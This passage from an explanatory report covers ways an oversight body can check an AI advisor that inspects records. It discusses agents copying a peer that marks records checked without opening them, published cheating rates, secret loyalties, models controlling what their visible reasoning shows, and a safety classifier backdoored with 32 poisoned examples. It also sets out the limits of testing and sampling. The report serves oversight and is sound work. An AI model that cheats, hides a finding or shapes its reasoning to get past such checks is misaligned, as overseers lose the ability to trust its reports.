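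Those agents were teammates, so the results may not apply to an advisor and the AI it checks. The results are more relevant to an oversight body that runs several agents of its own. If one agent marks records as checked without opening them, others that see its work may start doing the same. Advisors should therefore submit their findings before seeing one another's, which also makes it easier to measure how often they make the same mistakes.

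### What the available checks are worth

The most direct way to test an advisor's accuracy is to give it old cases with known answers. The advisor should not have been able to see these cases in training, and the overseer needs a fair number of them. An advisor that catches all of 20 test violations could still miss up to about 14% of such violations, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it catches all of 100, the figure falls to about 3%. Such tests are much less useful for detecting a narrow loyalty. If a loyalty shows in only one situation in 1,000, then 100 random cases have about a 10% chance of including one.

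Published cheating rates can help an overseer rule out some models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security company Gray Swan, shows how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios. In early December, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so the developer's name is a poor guide to a model's rate. If the lowest rate carried over to inspections, the AI would still cheat in about eight of every 1,000. A model that never cheats in public tests could also have a secret loyalty.

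Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it for signs that the advisor noticed job 118 and decided not to mention it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that this check has become less dependable, but that other methods cannot yet fully replace it. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weaker evidence that an advisor can be trusted, though incriminating reasoning is still strong evidence against it.

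Tools that read a model's internal activity could eventually show what its written reasoning leaves out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Loyalties pose a special difficulty because, as *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* points out, a model's loyalty to someone may be hard to distinguish from its ordinary knowledge of that person. To use such tools, an overseer also needs access to the model's internals, which it has with an open-weight model but usually not with a commercial one.

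If the overseer uses another AI to monitor its advisor, it has to test that AI as well. The same research agenda cites an experiment in which 32 corrupted training examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier. The backdoor affected the classifier's normal performance so little that testers could miss it.

People can also check the advisor's work without relying on any AI, by opening a random sample of the records it has cleared. As with the organization's own logs, a sample would probably reveal widespread problems but miss an isolated one. If the only bad record were job 118's, staff who opened 60 of the 1,000 records would have a 94% chance of missing it.
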